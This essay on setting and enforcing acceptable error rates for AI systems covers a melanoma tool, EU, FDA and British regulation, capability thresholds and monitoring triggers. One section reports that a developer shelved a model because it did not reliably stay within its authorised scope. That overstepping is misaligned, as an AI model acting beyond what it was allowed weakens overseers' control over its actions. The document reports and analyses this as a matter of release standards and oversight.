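A car with both a camera and a radar can stop for a pedestrian whom only one of them detects. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. But suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses happen because ice covers both sensors. Then both miss about one pedestrian in 10,000, roughly 100 times as many as the multiplication predicts. A third sensor covered by the same ice wouldn't prevent those misses, although multiplying the three probabilities would give one in a billion.

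Like two dermatologists, two tools with no parts in common can still miss the same difficult melanomas. Suppose that two tools each miss 1% of melanomas that are easy to recognise and 41% of those that are hard, and that one melanoma in ten is hard. Each misses 5% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind, the chance that both miss a melanoma is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7%,

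instead of the 0.25% expected from independent errors. The second tool catches only two-thirds of the first one's misses, though it finds 95% of melanomas by itself.

The best backup fails for different reasons than the model does, as a person often will. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists and an AI tool together found 115 cancers, ten of which only the tool had flagged. One radiologist and the tool would have missed four or five of the 115. Two language models trained on much the same text are a weaker combination, and a model's confidence score is hardly a backup, because whatever misleads the model can also make it confident. Engineers should look for anything the model and its backup share, such as a power supply, a camera, training data or a software update, and measure how often both fail on the same cases.

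### Simple limits and a smaller domain

Some safeguards work without having to recognise an error, such as the filter that keeps adult-rated films off children's accounts. The clinic can hold its booking agent's letters for an hour so that staff can recall them. It can also stop the agent after three cancellations in a day until someone approves more, which limits the harm if the agent chooses the wrong patients. Such limits cover only harms that someone anticipated. For example, pharmacy software that blocks any dose above the approved maximum will still allow a lower dose that is wrong for a particular patient.

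Restricting which cases a model handles can also bring its error rate within the limit. Suppose the lesion tool misses 2% of melanomas on the body and 17% on the scalp, and a fifth of melanomas are on the scalp. Its overall miss rate is 5%. If dermatologists see every scalp lesion directly, the tool's own miss rate falls to 2%. Unlike abstention, this doesn't depend on the tool's confidence, because a nurse can see where the lesion is. It does require more appointments, and the clinic's tests must include enough scalp cases to reveal the problem.

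### When there is still a gap

Suppose the tool misses 24% of melanomas in patients with dark skin and reviewers catch 40% of those misses. About 14% of the melanomas would still go undetected, far above the clinic's limit of 3%. The clinic should then stop using the tool for these patients and send them straight to a dermatologist, provided it has enough appointments. If they had to wait months while other patients got an answer the same day, the clinic would be meeting its limit by giving them worse care.

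Delay makes sense when the clinic lacks something specific that it is likely to get, such as a test on 99 melanomas from the group in question or a second camera. The clinic should set a date to reconsider. If current practice is worse than the tool with its safeguards, a limited trial may do less harm than waiting.

The clinic should refuse the tool if an error could do serious, irreversible harm and nobody can reliably prevent the error or catch it in time. It should also refuse if the tool doesn't help the dermatologist find more cancers and is safe only when she examines every patient as carefully as before. Patients would then be no better off, and the clinic would be paying for the tool as well as the dermatologist.

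## What regulators and developers require before and after release

A vendor usually needs legal permission to sell a lesion tool to clinics. Regulators in Europe, the United States and Britain require evidence of the tool's performance, but they rarely set a minimum level. Companies that build general-purpose AI models mostly decide for themselves what to release, based more on what a model can do than on how often it fails.

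### An "appropriate level of accuracy"

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, which are either systems for listed uses, such as education and law enforcement, or AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. The lesion tool would probably fall into the second group. The film system falls into neither, so the Act sets no accuracy requirement for it.

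Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout its life. Accuracy here means the system's ability to do the task it was designed for, not accuracy in the statistical sense. The European Commission gave this definition to the bodies that write technical standards, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain.

Under Article 9, the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act therefore requires a number, but the provider chooses it. Annex IV requires the provider to document, among other things, its metrics, why they are appropriate, the overall accuracy it expects and the accuracy for specific groups of people. A vendor that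 wrote only "95% accurate" would have to explain why accuracy is a sensible measure for a rare cancer and add the results for patients with dark skin.

Most providers may assess their own compliance, and national authorities can fine them up to €15 million if their assessment is wrong. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say these fines start in August 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 has since moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

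### Four choices behind one number

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that judging whether a system is accurate enough means choosing which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. Suppose that in a vendor's test, its tool finds 190 of 200 melanomas and clears 680 of 800 harmless moles.

Whether the tool meets a standard depends first on the metric, because its accuracy is 87% but its sensitivity is 95%. If the vendor combines sensitivity and specificity into a balanced accuracy of 90%, a tool that missed three times as many melanomas could get the same score by raising fewer false alarms. The measured sensitivity is also uncertain, because detecting 190 of 200 melanomas is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 92%. If the threshold is 95%, the tool passes on its measured result but fails if the vendor has to allow for that uncertainty.

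Measurement is the easiest of the four to get wrong without noticing. If photographs of the same patient appear in both the training data and the test, the test is too easy. A vendor can prevent this by splitting the data by patient, but that makes it harder to keep other features of the photographs in proportion. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also warn about combinations of attributes. A test of 1,000 people could have the right number of women (500) and of people with dark skin (50), but no women with dark skin.

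In January 2026, European standards bodies were still drafting prEN 18229-2, a standard on accuracy and robustness. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to have met the legal duties it covers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect prEN 18229-2 to let providers decide how many misses are acceptable, because EU standards typically avoid hard questions of value and there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across so many uses. They doubt that two narrower technical reports, on computer vision and on language tasks, will settle such questions either.

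If they are right, a provider could follow the standard and still choose a threshold that most patients would reject. Where the provider assesses itself, an authority might not look at that choice until the system was in use.

### Diagnostic AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general pass mark for diagnostic AI. A company whose tool resembles a device already on the market usually has to show that the two are substantially equivalent. Small losses in performance can add up when each new device is compared with an earlier one, as they can across successive versions of one tool. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, the FDA reviews the evidence directly and sets conditions that later devices of that kind must also meet.

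DermaSensor was a new kind of device, and a general rule requiring at least 50% specificity would have excluded it. The FDA accepted it for a limited role, in which a doctor has already found the lesion suspicious and doesn't rely on the device alone. The agency also required the company to test it further after release, in patient groups that had few melanomas in the earlier studies.

Numerical goals exist for some narrow tasks. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The goals set before its main trial were sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. In 819 patients, it met both, with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%, so the trial didn't establish that the device's true sensitivity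 is above 85%. Makers of software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue have often used a goal of 80% for both measures. Such goals apply only to a particular kind of device.

The FDA also lets manufacturers get certain future changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes each planned change, how it will test the result and what could go wrong. The lesion tool's vendor might get permission to retrain the tool for a new camera, provided the new version misses no more than 3 in 100 melanomas on a fresh test. A change outside the plan would generally need another review.

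### Britain's plan for continuous monitoring

In September 2026, Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which had set it up a year earlier. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the main ones. The Commission wants AI devices to be monitored in real use throughout their working life, not just approved once. New models would first get a provisional authorisation and work under close supervision until they were shown to be safe.

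HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the first hospitals to use such a model would have to show they were ready for it. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly, follow a set process for reporting any decline, and could face fines for breaking the rules. The Commission also found that many manufacturers classify their own software in the lowest risk class, so regulators know little about its risks. According to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*, the recommendations include removing a product's approval if it stops working effectively.

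The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this brings no immediate legal changes. The MHRA promised draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026 and a detailed timetable by spring 2027. It committed only to exploring staged authorisation and stronger enforcement powers, as Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports.

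The hard part will be deciding when to grant a model full authorisation and when to withdraw it. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked the MHRA to define "escalation triggers" for AI devices, but the MHRA's announcement of the recommendations contains no figures for them. The L-plates will need figures too. By the rule of three, a tool must detect 59 melanomas without a miss to show a sensitivity of 95%. The hypothetical screening programme, with 100 melanomas a year, would take about seven months to reach that number, plus the time needed to discover any misses. A three-month trial there might reveal a very bad tool, but it would be too short to show 95% sensitivity.

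### Capability thresholds

Medical regulators assess whether a tool is good enough. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also assess whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out serious cyberattacks. They define levels of ability in advance, called capability thresholds, and commit to stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has reached one. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Reaching that threshold didn't prevent the model's release, which began two days later with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

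Developers use capability as a proxy for risk mainly because they can test it before release. The risk itself depends on facts that nobody knows well:

extra successful attacks per year = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × increase in each one's chance of success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack, and that its help raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point. If safeguards stop 99% of them, the model leads on average to one extra successful attack every ten years. With the same capability, it leads to one a year if safeguards stop 90%, and ten a year if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

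*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that developers' emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. Established risk management starts from a tolerable level of risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold doesn't limit that risk, because a model's abilities don't determine how many people will misuse it or how well the safeguards work.

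The developers' best reply is that a made-up probability would be worse than a measured capability. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt such an attack, and Ziosi and colleagues themselves describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature. Even capability is hard to measure, because it depends on the model's prompts, tools and surrounding systems.

That is a good reason to test capability, but it doesn't justify leaving the acceptable risk unstated. If the developer in the example would tolerate one extra attack per century, its safeguards have to stop 99.9% of attempts. The inputs are guesses, but outsiders could dispute them, and the developer would have a target for testing its safeguards, which a promise of "stronger safeguards" doesn't provide without a tolerated risk.

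### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A capability threshold also leaves out how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions, even though the model had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. But it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October 2026, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

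This is evidence that a developer will sometimes apply a release standard even when doing so is expensive. But most of the standard is not public. Of the seven parts of a complete standard, the public knows roughly what counted as a failure and what OpenAI did about it. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many tasks it tested, how often the model exceeded its scope, how serious the violations were or what rate it would have accepted. It is also unclear whether OpenAI set that rate before seeing the results.

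These gaps matter because "not reliably" could describe a model that oversteps in one task in ten or one in 10,000. If OpenAI later releases a corrected version, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model improved or the company relaxed its limit. OpenAI has reason to keep the test tasks secret, since a developer could train a model on published ones. But it could publish the failure rate and the limit without revealing the tasks, or let an outside evaluator confirm them.

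### Monitoring without the right answers

For many systems, the error rate is hard to monitor after release because the right answers arrive late or never. The film company knows by the next morning whether viewers finished their films, but the clinic learns of a missed melanoma only when the patient comes back, which may take months.

Suppose the clinic sees 200 melanomas a month and a faulty update raises the tool's miss rate from 3% to 10%. The tool will then miss 14 more melanomas a month. If nobody discovers this for six months, 84 more patients will have gone home with an undetected melanoma.

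The outcomes known early are also a misleading sample. Patients the tool refers see a dermatologist, so the clinic soon learns about false alarms, but most patients it clears get no further test. In the screening programme, tool A finds 95 of 100 melanomas. If doctors have diagnosed only two of the five it missed by the end of the year, the programme will calculate a sensitivity of 95 out of 97, or 98%.

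Tool A clears 8,420 people, five of whom have melanoma, so a random sample of 500 would include none of the five about three-quarters of the time. Dermatologists can find missed melanomas more efficiently by checking the cleared patients whom the tool rated closest to the referral threshold. If four of the five are in the closest tenth, they can find them by reviewing 842 photographs. They should also check a small random sample of the rest, because a malfunctioning tool may rate the melanomas it misses far below the threshold.

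In the meantime, the clinic can watch for signs that don't require a diagnosis, such as a new camera, more blurred photographs, a change in the patients' ages, or a rise or fall in the share of patients the tool refers. Within days, these signs can give the clinic reason to investigate, though they don't prove that the tool is making more mistakes. For example, referrals may fall because the tool has stopped recognising melanomas or because a campaign has brought in many healthy people. When the cancer registry later supplies the diagnoses, the clinic should recalculate the miss rate.

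### Triggers fixed in advance

The clinic should decide before the tool goes into service which results will lead to a review, a return to the previous version or permanent withdrawal. Once managers have paid for a system and reorganised their staff around it, they will find reasons to wait for more data before acting.

A trigger also has to allow for chance. If the tool's miss rate is right at the 3% limit, the clinic can expect 6 misses a month among 200 melanomas. Acting on more than 6 would mean a false alarm in 39% of months. Acting only on 11 or more would cut that to 4%. This higher trigger would catch a tool that misses 10% of melanomas in 99% of months, but one that misses 5% in only 42%. The clinic should also add up misses over several months to catch a smaller decline. For a group with only one or two melanomas a month, it may need to combine results from several clinics or years.

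The clinic's rules might look like this (all values invented).

| What happens | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| The share of patients referred is outside its usual range for two weeks | Dermatologists review a sample of cleared patients within five days |
| The vendor or the clinic changes the software or camera | The clinic uses the new version only after it passes a local test |
| Follow-up finds 11 or more misses among a month's 200 melanomas | The clinic stops the tool the same day, and restores the previous version if that version passes on the same cases |
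| The tool clears one patient whose doctor had recorded a suspected melanoma | The clinic stops the tool at once |
| Neither version passes, or nobody has found the cause after 60 days | The clinic withdraws the tool and calls back patients it may have missed |

The single suspected melanoma is enough to stop the tool because a simple software rule should make that error impossible. If the error occurs, the rule has failed, and the number of patients affected is not yet known.

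These actions have to be possible when they are needed. Returning to the previous version requires a copy that works with the clinic's current camera, and stopping the tool requires dermatologists who can take over. The plan should name someone who can order a stop without the vendor's agreement, and state what evidence would allow a restart. For the booking agent, staff also need a log of its actions, because returning to an earlier version doesn't reinstate cancelled appointments.

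The film company can automate nearly all of this. If failed evenings rise from 5 to 7 in 100 after an update, its software can restore the old version overnight. A false alarm does little harm, so the company can set a sensitive trigger.

### Should the law set the number?

The best argument for numerical limits in law is that they can be enforced. Two inspectors could disagree about whether a lesion tool's accuracy is "appropriate", but they would agree on whether it missed more than 3 melanomas in 100 in a specified test. If a public body sets the number beforehand, a company can't choose a threshold to fit its results. This also lets people who answer to the public decide how much harm patients should accept, which is part of the appeal of Levy and Perl's proposal for a publicly set failure limit.

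The best argument for judging case by case is that the right error limit depends on what the system is for, such as whether it replaces a dermatologist or assists a general practitioner. A fixed limit can also go out of date. If the law allows a 5% miss rate when most tools miss 2%, companies have no legal reason to do better. If no tool can meet the limit, patients may be left with something worse. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" across the AI Act's many high-risk uses.

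They are right that no single number suits all those uses, but their argument doesn't rule out a number for one of them. The trial goals for IDx-DR show that a numerical goal can work when the task is narrow, the system's role is fixed and doctors agree on how to determine the correct diagnosis. Britain's requirement that self-driving cars match a careful and competent driver is a compromise, because it specifies what to compare the cars with without setting a numerical target.

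Article 9 already obliges providers to define thresholds before they test, which narrows the disagreement to who chooses the threshold and who gets to see it. For common, well-understood tasks with serious consequences, such as screening for a particular cancer, a public body should set a minimum for each role and revise it every few years. For other tasks, the provider can choose the threshold, but it should publish the threshold and its reasons before the final test. A regulator could then reject a bad threshold while the provider still had time to change the system.
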